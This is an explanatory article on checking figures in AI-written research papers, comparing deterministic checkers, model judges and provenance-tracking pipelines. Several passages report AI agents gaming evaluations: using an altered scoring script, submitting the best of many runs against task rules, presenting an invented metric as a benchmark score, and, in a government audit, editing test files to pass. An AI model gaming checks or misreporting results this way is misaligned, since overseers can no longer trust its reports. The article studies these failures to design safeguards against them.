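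The model accepted 102 of the 129 claims that the team had not used for tuning, and 91 of the 102 were traceable. Its precision was therefore 89%, the same as the deterministic checker's on these claims. Its recall was 97%, compared with 54% for the deterministic checker.

The model often failed to catch misattributed figures. In the full sample of 211 claims, it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed figures but rejected all six figures that were absent from the files. The deterministic checker accepted only seven of these 53 unsupported figures. A model may wrongly accept a claim when the right number appears next to a plausible label, though the study doesn't test why this model made these mistakes.

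The two methods make different mistakes, so they are more useful together. The table groups the 129 claims by both methods' verdicts, with counts calculated from the study's published totals.

| Deterministic checker | Opus 5.5 | Claims | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 (98%) |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 (14%) |

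The model rejected five of the checker's six wrong certifications without rejecting any of its correct ones. It also identified 40 of the 43 traceable claims that the checker had left uncertified. With so few claims, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 90%, rather than 98%.

These results may overstate the model's accuracy because the annotators saw the same three entries as the model. The annotators could open other files, but if they relied on those entries and the true source was missing, they and the model could have made the same mistake. The model also depends on the checker's search to find the entries.

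### Two judges with access to the whole folder

GPT-6 Astra, the official judge for *Into the Unknown*, can open every file in a submission. For each criterion, it gives a written reason and points to the evidence. Lee and colleagues report that the agents took 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, and grading them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 12. Astra had passed six, using the same instructions, checklist and scoring code. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra had failed and failed one that Astra had passed.

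If the judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 14. The results on individual criteria are stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 is more lenient. The share of criteria it marked as failed was 5.4 percentage points lower per submission, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.014).

The judges nevertheless ranked the three groups of agents in the same order:

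| Developer of the agent | Submissions | Criteria failed by Astra | Criteria failed by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight developers | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus 5.5 is an Anthropic model, and the share of criteria it failed was 8.6 points below Astra's for Anthropic's agents, the largest gap for any group. This could be a sign of favouritism, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The result also depends on how leniency is measured. Astra failed only 3.5% of the criteria for OpenAI's agents, so the gap there could not have exceeded 3.5 points. In relative terms, Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards OpenAI's agents, with 63% fewer failures than Astra, compared with 51% fewer for Anthropic's.

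The two judges also ran in different software with different file-access rules, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the whole set-up, not to the model alone.

### Consistency and correctness

Both judges appeared consistent when they graded the same submission again. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 gave the same answer on 98–100% of the criteria and Astra on 93–99%. However, only four submissions had repeat gradings from Opus 5.5.

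In a larger test by Lee and colleagues, verdicts on whole papers were less stable. Each judge graded the same 52 submissions four times. Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. But Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual integrity criteria, giving the same rating all four times for 92.7% of them, compared with 87.6% for Astra.

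Both results are possible because a paper must pass every criterion. A changed grade on one criterion changes the verdict only if the paper passes all the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 grade 26 of their 30 submissions only once, so some of the 12 submissions it passed might fail a second grading.

A judge that always gives the same answer may still be wrong. In the same test, Astra was perfectly consistent on whether a paper was both honest and complete, but only because it never passed one. Grading repeatedly and taking a majority vote can remove random errors, but not systematic ones. For example, a judge that never compares the training times in the configuration file will miss the unequal training in the invented experiment on all four attempts.

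The two judges disagreed on 438 criteria, and nobody has established which was right. Opus 5.5 may have missed real faults, or Astra may have marked sound work as failing. People would have to open the files and check the disputed criteria to find out.

Lee and colleagues compared Astra's verdicts with comments from the scientists who set the problems. The scientists named 133 major weaknesses in the agents' papers. The checklists covered 94% of these, and Astra's verdict matched the scientist's on 83% of those covered. For 73 comments on scientific quality and impact, coverage was 75% and agreement was 64%. The comparison included only criticisms that the scientists made, so these figures do not measure how often Astra raises unfounded ones.

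The judge had trouble distinguishing comparisons with earlier work from an explanation of how that work motivated a new method. In one disagreement, a scientist correctly objected that a paper summarised earlier work without giving this explanation. Astra rated the paper's engagement with earlier work as substantive, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others.

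### The case for and against model judges

A model can read evidence that a program with fixed rules cannot, such as papers and result files in unfamiliar formats. It can also compare a method section with a script, or look for experiments that the paper describes but the agent never ran.

Cost limits how closely a model can check a paper. The 99 submissions that went through the deterministic checker contain an average of 147 eligible numbers each, so examining them one at a time would take about 147 model calls per paper. Astra instead answers only two or three questions per paper about whether numbers are traceable. Cost also led Alfaqeeh and colleagues to grade most submissions only once with their second judge. The deterministic checker costs almost nothing to rerun.

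A model may also repeat its own errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model reviewed work containing known errors. When the same model reviewed the work a second time, its performance fell and false positives rose by 62%. In an earlier report, Song attributed this to the model reinforcing its own false confidence. Reviewing in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation, gave an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the same session, a difference small enough to be chance.

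A different model can catch errors that the first one misses, but the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of Song's study. Agreement between two models is useful evidence only if the models don't tend to miss the same errors.

### How to divide the work

For numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that the deterministic checker certify what it can and that a model sort the rest for a person to review. Their 129 claims, 35 of which were unsupported, give an idea of how much reading this saves if the model also looks at the certified claims:

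- Both methods accepted 52 claims. A reviewer who skips these will miss one unsupported figure.
- The model rejected 27 claims. A reviewer who starts here will find 24 unsupported figures.
- The model alone accepted the other 50. Reading them as well will uncover ten more.

The reviewer would find 34 of the 35 unsupported figures by reading 77 claims instead of 129. The saving would be smaller in a typical paper, because the sample contains more certified claims than usual. If the reviewer has time for only the 27 rejected claims, they will miss about a third of the unsupported figures.

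A script should compute averages, differences and comparisons. A model can suggest which stored results a sentence refers to, and a person should confirm the choice.

A model with access to the whole folder is most useful for comparing method and code, because no fixed set of rules can do this. The judge should give the file and line behind each fault so that someone can confirm it. For example, "The configuration file sets 40 passes for the method and 20 for the baseline" is easier to confirm than "the comparison appears fair", which is just another summary. If the judge finds nothing, the paper may still contain faults, since none of these studies measured how many faults a judge with full access misses in ordinary papers.

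Verdicts on whole papers are more useful for comparing agents than for certifying any one paper. Astra and Opus 5.5 agreed on which group of agents had the fewest faults, but one passed twice as many submissions as the other. Anyone who publishes a pass rate should therefore name the judge and say how many times it graded each paper. The scientists' comments on Astra's gradings suggest that people who know the field still need to judge whether the research is good.

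## Building verification into a research pipeline

A checker that starts from a finished paper has to infer where each number came from. A research pipeline can avoid most of that guesswork by saving the source of every number as it runs. It has to record each run, write the paper from those records, check the text against them, and decide which claims to release.

### Recording each run

The program that launches the experiments should create the records, because an agent that keeps its own records can also make mistakes in them. Before a run starts, the program assigns an identifier and saves the code version, the settings, the seed and a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different hash. When the run ends, the program adds the results and locks the record. In the invented experiment, the record for the method's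 second seed might look like this:

```
run:           method-seed2-v1
code version:  4f1c9e2
data hash:     9b07d3a1
epochs:        40
seed:          2
status:        finished
quantity:      single-run accuracy
value:         0.8203
```

The writing agent can read this record but cannot change it. The identifier exists before the run starts, so a run that crashes or gives a poor result still leaves a trace. The scoring script needs the same protection, since AutoResearchClaw used an altered copy on one task.

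The pipeline should also save the plan. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the AI Scientist planned to test several values of k, the number of parts into which it split the data. A later change to the code left only one value, but the resulting paper still described the full range. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing such requirements in a permanent, structured form so that a program can compare the finished experiment with them. For the invented experiment, the plan would be a list of six expected runs. Such a list would also have exposed the four experiments that Claude Fable 5 overlooked.

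A script then calculates the averages and saves them as records of their own:

```
id:        method-mean
quantity:  mean accuracy
runs:      method-seed1-v1, method-seed2-v1, method-seed3-v1
value:     0.814133
```

Widely used tools such as MLflow and DVC already save much of this information about runs and data. But Rasheed and colleagues point out that these tools show what a system ran and don't connect each claim in a paper to its evidence. The writing step has to make that connection.

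### Inserting figures instead of typing them

For more than 20 years, statisticians have had tools that insert computed results into a document. Sweave, released in 2002, lets an author put code in the statistical language R inside a LaTeX document. Building the document runs the code and replaces it with its output, so the numbers in the text change when the data change. Its successor, knitr, released in 2012, also supports other languages and document formats.

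Nobody wants to retrain six models every time they correct a comma, so a template for an experimental paper should read from the saved records. In the invented experiment, the writing agent could produce this:

```
The method reaches a {method-mean: quantity} of {method-mean: value}
over {method-mean: number of runs} seeds, against {baseline-mean: value}
for the baseline, a gain of {gain: value} percentage points. We trained
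the method for {method: epochs} epochs and the baseline for
{baseline: epochs}.
```

A program fills in the gaps and rounds the values, producing this text: "The method reaches a mean accuracy of 81.4% over 3 seeds, against 80.8% for the baseline, a gain of 0.65 percentage points. We trained the method for 40 epochs and the baseline for 20." The second sentence shows that training was unequal, contrary to the original draft.

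The agent can still choose the wrong record. If it picked seed 2, the sentence would report 82.0%, but it would also include that record's description, "single-run accuracy", and give the number of runs as 1. This protection works only if the template takes both the description and the value from the record. If the agent types the word "mean" itself, the template will produce the same false sentence as before. In a table, a script should fill in the row and column labels as well as the numbers, since a correct score in the wrong row is still misattributed.

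### Linking numbers to code or data

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an earlier system that analyses a dataset and writes a paper about it in roughly an hour. Before the model writes the results section, a program gives every number in the earlier outputs a unique label. The model types the numbers itself but must link each one to a label, and a program rejects the section if a link is missing or leads to the wrong label.

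For a derived figure such as a difference, the model writes a formula and a short explanation instead of the answer. The program calculates the value and lists the formula in an appendix. If the model needs a number that the outputs do not contain, it must write "[unknown]", which makes the system abandon the paper. A reader can click from a number in the paper to its formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

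A false claim can still get through. If the model called 82.0% the mean but linked it to the result for seed 2, the program would accept the link, because it does not test whether the word "mean" fits. But a reader who clicked the number would find the mistake quickly.

Ifargan and colleagues checked many of the system's papers by hand. Of ten papers where the system chose its own research question, eight had correct analyses and only minor problems with wording. The other two had serious errors. In one of them, the analysis was right but the conclusions went beyond it. The tables in all ten papers still correctly reported what the code had calculated.

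When Ifargan and colleagues gave the system a complex question from a published study, 90% of its papers contained errors. With a simpler version of the question, the rate fell to 10–20%. With two or three one-sentence comments from a person, the system produced accurate papers even for the complex question. These figures do not measure the benefit of linking, because the researchers added the links later and demonstrated them on separate papers. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

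*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots that answer questions from official statistics. Each statistic has a record containing an identifier, quantity, country, year, value and unit. The model writes a number with the identifier of its record. The program that displays the answer compares the number with the record and adds a "verified" mark only if they match. A number without an identifier appears unmarked. The model can't fake the mark by typing a tick, because the program ignores such symbols.

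Solatorio defines four ways for a number to match:

| Rule | The number matches if | Does 82.0% match a stored mean of 81.4133%? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the stored value | No |
| Rounded | Both values are the same after rounding to a chosen precision | Not at one decimal |
| Alias | The two differ only by an approved unit or scale, such as "5K" for 5,000 | No |
| Tolerance | It is within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" | Yes, if the margin is 1% and the text reads "about 82.0%" |

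The rounding rule can accept a misreported figure because it rounds both the reported and the stored value. When rounding to whole numbers, a reported growth rate of 6.4% matches a stored 5.7%, since both round to 6. A research pipeline can avoid this by rounding only the stored value, to as many decimals as the paper gives.

Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer, when it covers only the number. A model may also leave out identifiers, so many correct numbers appear unmarked. A chatbot can show a number as unverified and let the user decide, but a research pipeline can refuse to build a paper while any result lacks a source.

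### How ScientistOne checks its own papers

ScientistOne, released in May 2026, checks evidence both before and after it writes the paper. Meng and colleagues divide the work into seven steps:

1. A model reads the literature notes, logs, scores and code, then writes an outline. Every factual claim in the outline carries a tag that names its evidence, such as a line in the experiment log.
2. A program checks the tags. It tests whether each source exists, whether the main score matches the best run, and whether the baselines have a known source.
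3. A model looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair baselines.
4. A model rewrites the outline to correct both kinds of problem.
5. Other model calls turn the outline into a paper, one section at a time.
6. A program called the Claim Verifier compares every claim in the draft with its source.
7. A model rewrites or deletes the claims that failed, and removes all the tags.

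The system runs steps 2 to 4 up to twice, and stops early if no problems remain or the number of problems stops falling. If too few claims have support, it abandons the paper.

The second check is necessary because a model can introduce new errors when it turns a sound outline into prose. The Claim Verifier uses a different test for each type of claim. For a citation, a language model judges whether the cited work's abstract supports the sentence. For a description of method, the program measures how much the wording overlaps with the tagged part of the log. For a number, it looks for a value within 5% of the reported one, on the tagged line or within three lines of it.

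In 15 papers, the program found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98.1%). Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program, such as treating the "80GB" in a description of a graphics processor as a result. Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches.

However, a 5% tolerance is too loose for many research claims. In the invented experiment, it allows about four percentage points in either direction:

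| Claim in the draft | True value | Range accepted at 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method reaches 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.3–85.5% | Passes |
| Baseline reaches 80.5% | 80.8% | 76.7–84.8% | Passes |
| Gain of 1.5 points | 0.65 points | 0.62–0.68 points | Fails |

All six single-run accuracies lie within 2% of one another, so a test with a 5% tolerance couldn't tell the method from the baseline. It would catch the false gain only if a script had saved the true gain. Replacing the tolerance with ordinary rounding would solve the problem, because 81.4133% can be reported as 81.4% but not as 82.0%.

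Searching seven lines also makes chance matches more likely. If each line holds four numbers, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000, a made-up number in that range would match at least one of the 28 about a third of the time.

The log is a Markdown file that the agent maintains as it works, so not everything in it comes directly from the runs. If the agent copied a score into the log incorrectly, a paper that repeated the mistake would still pass. The 98.1% therefore measures the papers' agreement with the agent's log, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the original output.

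The main scores have better support. Step 2 compares them with the best run, and all 12 testable scores reproduced exactly in the cross-system audit. The audit can't show how much of this success comes from the tags and checks, because the systems differ in many other ways.

Removing the tags in step 7 makes the paper easier to read but also removes the links a reviewer would need. The system could save the tags in a separate file, or turn them into links as data-to-paper does.

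### Checking again after every change

If each average lists the runs it came from, a script can find every average that depends on a replaced run, recalculate it and rebuild the paper. Suppose the agent in the invented experiment fixes a bug and repeats all six runs. The record "method-mean" would still list the "v1" runs, so the pipeline would treat 81.4% as out of date even though the old files still contain it.

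He and colleagues designed ARATest to work like continuous integration, the practice of testing software after every change. When an agent adds results to the research record, the library tests the affected claims using only stored evidence, so the verdict arrives before anyone builds on the results. A slower mode runs new experiments in the background. If one contradicts a claim, the agent receives the result as feedback but can keep working, because the new experiment may have been a poor test. In trials of this mode on three research records, six of 11 checks supported the claim and none contradicted it.

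In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) applied a repeated check to a real paper. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash spent about 14 hours developing a way to reconstruct missing values in maps of sea temperature. Its reviewing agents found two bugs during the experiments, and correcting them made some earlier figures obsolete.

When the paper was complete, a person asked for an independent check with three parts. An agent compared the described methods with the functions in the code. It also used the experiment notes to search the paper for figures that a later run had replaced. Finally, a script called check_report.py tested 77 numerical claims against the result files, and all matched.

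Even so, the published text contains inconsistencies. The upper end of one range is 0.836 in two places and 0.837 in a third. One section describes the calibration data as the last 60 years of the training period, while another gives a range that covers only 60 monthly maps, or five years. The script's list may have omitted these statements, or its tolerance may have allowed the 0.001 difference. The errors may also have entered later, when Gemini 3.8 Flash reformatted the agent's finished draft for a workshop. A pipeline should therefore run its check on the exact file it will publish.

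Searching for old figures by their digits is also unreliable, because an old value may match a correct current one. Comparing run identifiers avoids this problem. The system that Chen, Meng and colleagues describe deletes intermediate files when a failed review invalidates them. This stops an agent from copying old results, but it also destroys the evidence of what changed. Marking the files as superseded would prevent the same error and keep the history.

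### Deciding what to release

After the checks, the pipeline needs a rule for each possible outcome:

| Outcome | Example from the invented experiment | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The value and description match a current record | A mean accuracy of 81.4% | Release |
| The record contradicts the claim | A gain of 1.5 points, when the record gives 0.65 | Block |
| The source is out of date | A mean from runs that the agent has since repeated | Block, then rebuild the paper |
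| The claim has no source | An accuracy of 83.6% that no file contains | Find the source, rerun the experiment or remove the claim |
| The wording is too vague to test | "The method consistently outperforms the baseline" | Send to a person |

A person should be able to lift a block after giving a written reason, because the record can also be wrong, as it was in half of the contradictions that ARATest reported. Neither the writing agent nor a language model that reviews its work should be able to lift a block.

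*Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) divides authority similarly. AI reviewers can suggest changes but cannot approve a claim. A person must approve the scope, literature, methods, evidence, claims, individual sections and final release, as well as any decision to overrule an AI reviewer. Each of these eight approval points has explicit conditions for refusal.

In a test of citations, two commercial models pressed to cover a topic fabricated up to 25% of their references and never flagged missing evidence. When the prompt included the rules from *Paper Pilot* (Jha and colleagues), they fabricated none and marked the gaps. *Paper Pilot* has only preliminary results for numerical claims, and its rules work only if the model follows the prompt. A pipeline should therefore enforce a rule in code wherever code can check it.

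Automatically deleting unsupported claims can remove accurate caveats. If the agent reports in the draft that the method's worst seed scored below the baseline's best but forgets to tag the sentence, a system that removes every untagged claim would delete the caveat and make the paper more favourable to the method. The person who approves the release should therefore see a list of deleted claims.

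A release rule can also address selective reporting by requiring the paper to report every test in the original plan. The sea-temperature study did this for one hypothesis. The agent decided in advance what would count as success for its forecasting method, and the paper reports that the method failed at all four forecasting distances.

### Records that other people can inspect

A pipeline's own records help the team that built it, but outside reviewers need a format they can read without learning a new system each time. Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory proposed one in August 2026, in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. The proposal treats each claim as an object with its own identifier, evidence and verdicts. The possible verdicts are supported, unsupported, contradicted and "needs human review". Their example is a claimed improvement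 of 4.2 points that the experiment log does not support. For the 82.0%, the log might contain these events:

| Event | What the log keeps |
|---|---|
| The six runs finish | Identifiers and hashes of the result files |
| The agent writes a draft | A hash of the text |
| A program extracts the claim | "Mean accuracy of 82.0%", with a link to the draft |
| The program attaches evidence | A link to "method-mean" and its value, 0.8141 |
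| A checker tests the claim | The verdict "contradicted", with both values |
| The agent corrects the text | A new claim of 81.4%, with a link to the old one |

The false claim stays in the log after the correction, so a reviewer could look up every claim that ever failed a check. They could also list the final claims that have no evidence, without reading thousands of model calls.

This format is a specification, not a tested tool. Yin and colleagues accept that full adoption may not be feasible soon, so they propose five minimum requirements:

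- Every important artefact has a permanent identifier.
- The log shows how one artefact led to another.
- Each score belongs to a particular artefact, not just to the run.
- Each claim has a link to its evidence.
- The log keeps human instructions and rejected candidates.

Besides an event log of how the work unfolded, a pipeline can produce a research package containing what a reader needs afterwards. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such package, called an agent-native research artefact (ARA). Its four folders hold the claims and planned experiments, the code, the history of what the researchers tried, and the raw results. Each claim links to an experiment, and each experiment to its results.

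Keeping the results in a separate folder lets a reviewer hide them from an agent that repeats the experiment. The agent then cannot copy the expected 81.4%, so a match is better evidence that the result is reproducible.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, AI agents given these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the ordinary paper and code. The success rate for reproducing experiments rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. The tests didn't measure how many false claims the format prevents.

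The history folder includes failed attempts, which papers usually leave out. *XScientist*, a system that uses a version of this format, also keeps discarded branches and repaired errors. *XScientist* (2026) points out that without them, a reader can't tell whether the agent changed its metric midway or dropped a baseline. The system's validator checks that the history is complete in form, for example that every link leads to an existing entry, but it can't detect an attempt that the agent never recorded. Saving a record before each run starts would help prevent such omissions.

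These packages can also contain summaries written by a model. One tool from Liu and colleagues builds the history by extracting events from conversations between the researcher and an agent, and another converts existing papers into the new format. The conversion can introduce errors, such as the swapped column headings that He and colleagues found in one table. Ordinary code should therefore copy the results, though a model can reasonably write the history.

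*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, a package that preserves a research session without turning it into a complete scientific argument. This takes less effort from the researcher, but readers must work out which results support which claims.

### Storage, reviewers' time and journal rules

The records need little storage. The six run records in the invented experiment, the averages and the template would take up a few kilobytes. Datasets and trained models are much larger and cause most of the difficulty. Because of them, the survey by Alfaqeeh and colleagues left out some of the largest submissions.

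A sensible compromise is to keep every small result file permanently and keep large files only for the runs that the paper relies on. For each remaining file, the pipeline can store a hash, which shows whether a copy obtained later matches the original. A hash would have exposed the web page that ReAgent found in place of a trained model. But a hash cannot restore a lost file, so deleting a model may make a result impossible to check without retraining the model.

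Reviewers' time is harder to save. Rasheed and colleagues argue that most of the effort in checking an AI-written report goes into tracing each claim to its evidence, and propose measuring this effort directly. The papers surveyed by Alfaqeeh and colleagues had an average of 147 eligible numbers each. If their automatic checker certified 23% of these, a reviewer would still have about 113 to check, which would take nearly two hours at one minute each.

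Agents can write papers faster than one reviewer can check them. According to Kong and colleagues, FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or 10 to 11 a day. At about two hours each, checking them would take about 20 hours of work a day. If the papers came with links to their records, a reviewer could skip most of the search for sources and concentrate on claims that fixed rules cannot settle.

Whether journals should require logs depends partly on which logs. Luo and colleagues recommend requiring both logs and code for AI-generated papers. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that structured results, a reproducible software environment and instructions for running the code should replace the PDF as the main publication in journals.

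Storing and sharing logs raises reasonable objections. Logs may contain patient data, commercial secrets or private conversations. Large archives cost money, which would burden small laboratories more. Authors could also invent the logs. Solatorio suggests that providers of statistics could digitally sign their data. A research pipeline could do the same with its records. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but not that its contents were true.

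Privacy may be the easiest of these problems to manage. As *AIPOCH Open-Science* notes, the event log that Yin and colleagues propose can keep an event's identity while hiding its contents. A reviewer could then see that a run existed without seeing a patient's data.

There is a strong case for journals to require that AI-written papers come with a list of all runs, the small result files, the script that calculates the averages, and links from the paper's figures to those results. This is a modest requirement because most of the material already exists in the agent's folder, and a program could check it before the paper reaches a reviewer. The case for publishing full transcripts is weaker, since they are long and more likely to contain private material, but editors could request them when a result looks suspicious. The evidence for such rules is still indirect, because it comes from tests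 of checkers and research systems, not from journals that have tried them.

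## What a verified number does not prove

Suppose the agent in the invented experiment corrects its draft to 81.4% and the paper passes every check in the pipeline. The figure then matches the mean of three stored accuracies, but comparing numbers with files cannot show whether the new method is really better.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós divide every check into three parts. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what a tool runs, such as a script or a simulation, which is a narrower sense than "any stored product". The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "p < 0.05".

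A reliable tool guarantees a correct verdict on the artefact it checks, but the artefact may not express the claim. In AI-run research, a language model usually writes the artefact. If a paper describes a test on all patients but the script drops those with missing data, the p-value is correct for the patients who remain, not for the test described in the paper.

Eigner and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the claim that the largest value of f(x) = x·e^(−x), for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is therefore false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Their system gave both readings to three mathematical tools, including Lean, a program that checks formal proofs:

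| Reading | Wolfram Language | Lean | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Proved | Inconclusive |

An agent free to choose could have tested only the rounded reading and reported "proved". No tool can tell which reading the author meant.

The same gap appears in mathematics. Eigner and colleagues cite a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AI systems to check that the meaning was preserved. The translations reportedly contained many statements that differed from the originals. They also cite a proof that no algorithm can detect every unfaithful translation.

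They propose three precautions. The system fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an agent can't swap in an easier claim. It writes each tool's version of a claim from that list, never from another tool's code. It then translates each artefact literally back into a sentence. In the invented experiment, that sentence might be "the script compares three models trained for 40 epochs with three trained for 20", which would reveal the unequal training.

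There is little evidence that these precautions work. The demonstration covered only two claims, and the same Claude model wrote the code for all three tools, so it could have repeated the same misreading in each. But the distinction is logical and does not depend on the demonstration.

### A score of 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1

An agent can report a real measurement of the wrong thing. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, one AutoResearchClaw paper was about arranging tables so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation. The benchmark scores this task from 0 to 1, but the paper reported 1,538,006.69.

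The system had added up the squared lengths of the reusable stretches of text, which was its own measure, and presented the total as the benchmark's score. The paper defined the measure, compared the new method with a baseline that scored 1,537,927.99, and drew reasonable conclusions. By that measure, the new method improved on the baseline by 0.005%.

A program that searched the system's own outputs for the figure would probably have found it under a fitting label. Meng and colleagues caught the problem by running the submitted code through the official scoring program, where the code crashed. Working code would also have exposed the problem, because the figure was above 1 and no official score can be. A range test would catch this case too, but it would miss an invented measure that ran from 0 to 1.

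A solution can corrupt the data and still get an accurate official score. On the same task, the DeepScientist solution that moved values between columns scored 0.697, and the score passed when Meng and colleagues reran the code. The code reordered the columns differently for each block of rows, then restored the original column names, so values ended up under the wrong headings. The scoring program missed this because it checked the number of rows and the total number of characters, which reordering doesn't change.

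### The best of many equal runs

A figure can also be genuine and correctly labelled but unrepresentative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether AI models can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. According to a summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026), the best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of its gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

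The agents submitted the best of many nearly identical runs for each dataset, which broke the task's rules. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose n runs differ only in their random seeds, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score is

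μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) = n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The value of c(n) depends only on the number of runs.

Suppose the new method in the invented experiment is no better than the baseline, with a true mean of 80.8%. Its standard deviation is 0.56 points, as in its three stored runs.

| Number of runs | c(n) | Expected best accuracy |
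|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 81.6% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.2% |

If a useless method is run ten times, its expected best score is 81.6%, which is higher than the real method's mean of 81.4%. Any of these scores would match the result files.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates the reported scores more than choosing one run by its average score. If an agent tests on four datasets and picks one run by its average, good luck on one dataset partly cancels bad luck on another, which halves the inflation when luck on each dataset is independent. Picking the best run for each dataset removes this cancellation, so the inflation stays at full size however many datasets there are.

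Differences between runs are often large enough to be mistaken for improvements. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software faults. The same agent's success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2–3 points may be noise.

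*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) measured the effect directly. Its agents searched for better settings for neural networks that solve a physics equation in which one quantity should stay constant. The settings chosen for the smallest error in that quantity had an error of 0.00066 during the search, but a higher error in all ten retrainings. Other settings, chosen by a different criterion, had an error of 0.0014, close to the average of their retrainings. This difference is expected, because selection mainly makes results on the measure used for selecting look better than they are. Selection exaggerated a real improvement, since both sets of settings still reduced the baseline's error more than a hundredfold on average.

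Agents also mistake ordinary results for progress while they work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' interpretations of their experiments with the logged results:

| | Training a small language model faster | Designing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a logged result | 310 | 150 |
| Of those the agent called an improvement, share that beat its previous best | 16% | 29% |
| Of those the agent called an improvement, share that later experiments built on | 91% | 52% |

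In the hardware task, 20% of the results that agents interpreted as no improvement had in fact beaten the previous best, so the agents' interpretations were not very informative. The language-model figures come from only eight agent runs, and the comparison does not distinguish bad luck from other causes, such as a poor choice of baseline.

Picking the best of several attempts is reasonable when the goal is one good program. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that a few attempts are enough for this if the evaluator first removes programs that broke the rules. Ranking different agents or models takes tens of runs. But the score used to pick the best attempt should not be the score reported in the paper. In that study, data from a later year showed how much the gains in the tuning year were overstated. In the invented experiment, the agent could choose its settings, retrain with new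 seeds and report only the new mean. A complete list of runs would let a reader confirm this. Finished papers seldom reveal selection, so Luo and colleagues had to build special tests to detect it.

### Leaked test data and scores that never change

If test items leak into the training data, the model can memorise the answers. Suppose this happens only to the new method, which would otherwise match the baseline, and the model gets every leaked item right. Its accuracy is then

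80.8% + q × 19.2 points

where q is the share of test items that leaked. A leak of just 3.4% produces the whole gain of 0.65 points. The gain would appear with every seed, and a rerun would confirm it. A program can search for items that occur in both sets, though slightly altered copies are harder to find.

A script that writes a constant also looks consistent. Eigner and colleagues suggest a perturbation test, which changes one input that should matter and runs the check again. If the check still passes, it never used that input. If someone shuffled the test labels in the invented experiment, the score from a real evaluation would fall to chance, but a script that writes 0.8141 would write it again. The test would also expose a script that adds random noise to a fixed success rate. Eigner and colleagues do not report how many faults such tests find.

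### Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

These checks don't help if the agent can rewrite the evidence. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts of its own agent evaluations for cheating and published the findings in late 2025. In tests that ask agents to fix software, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek sometimes edited the test files, for instance by changing the expected output or skipping a failing test. OpenAI's o4-mini did this most often, eight times in 498 tasks. The edits never worked, because the scoring system restores the original files before grading.

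The agent being examined should therefore not control the record. Protected storage prevents later changes, but it also preserves any false value that the agent's script wrote. It is safer to keep the test labels away from the agent and have a separate program compare the trained model's predictions with them and write the accuracy. The agent then cannot enter 0.8141 unless the predictions reach that accuracy.

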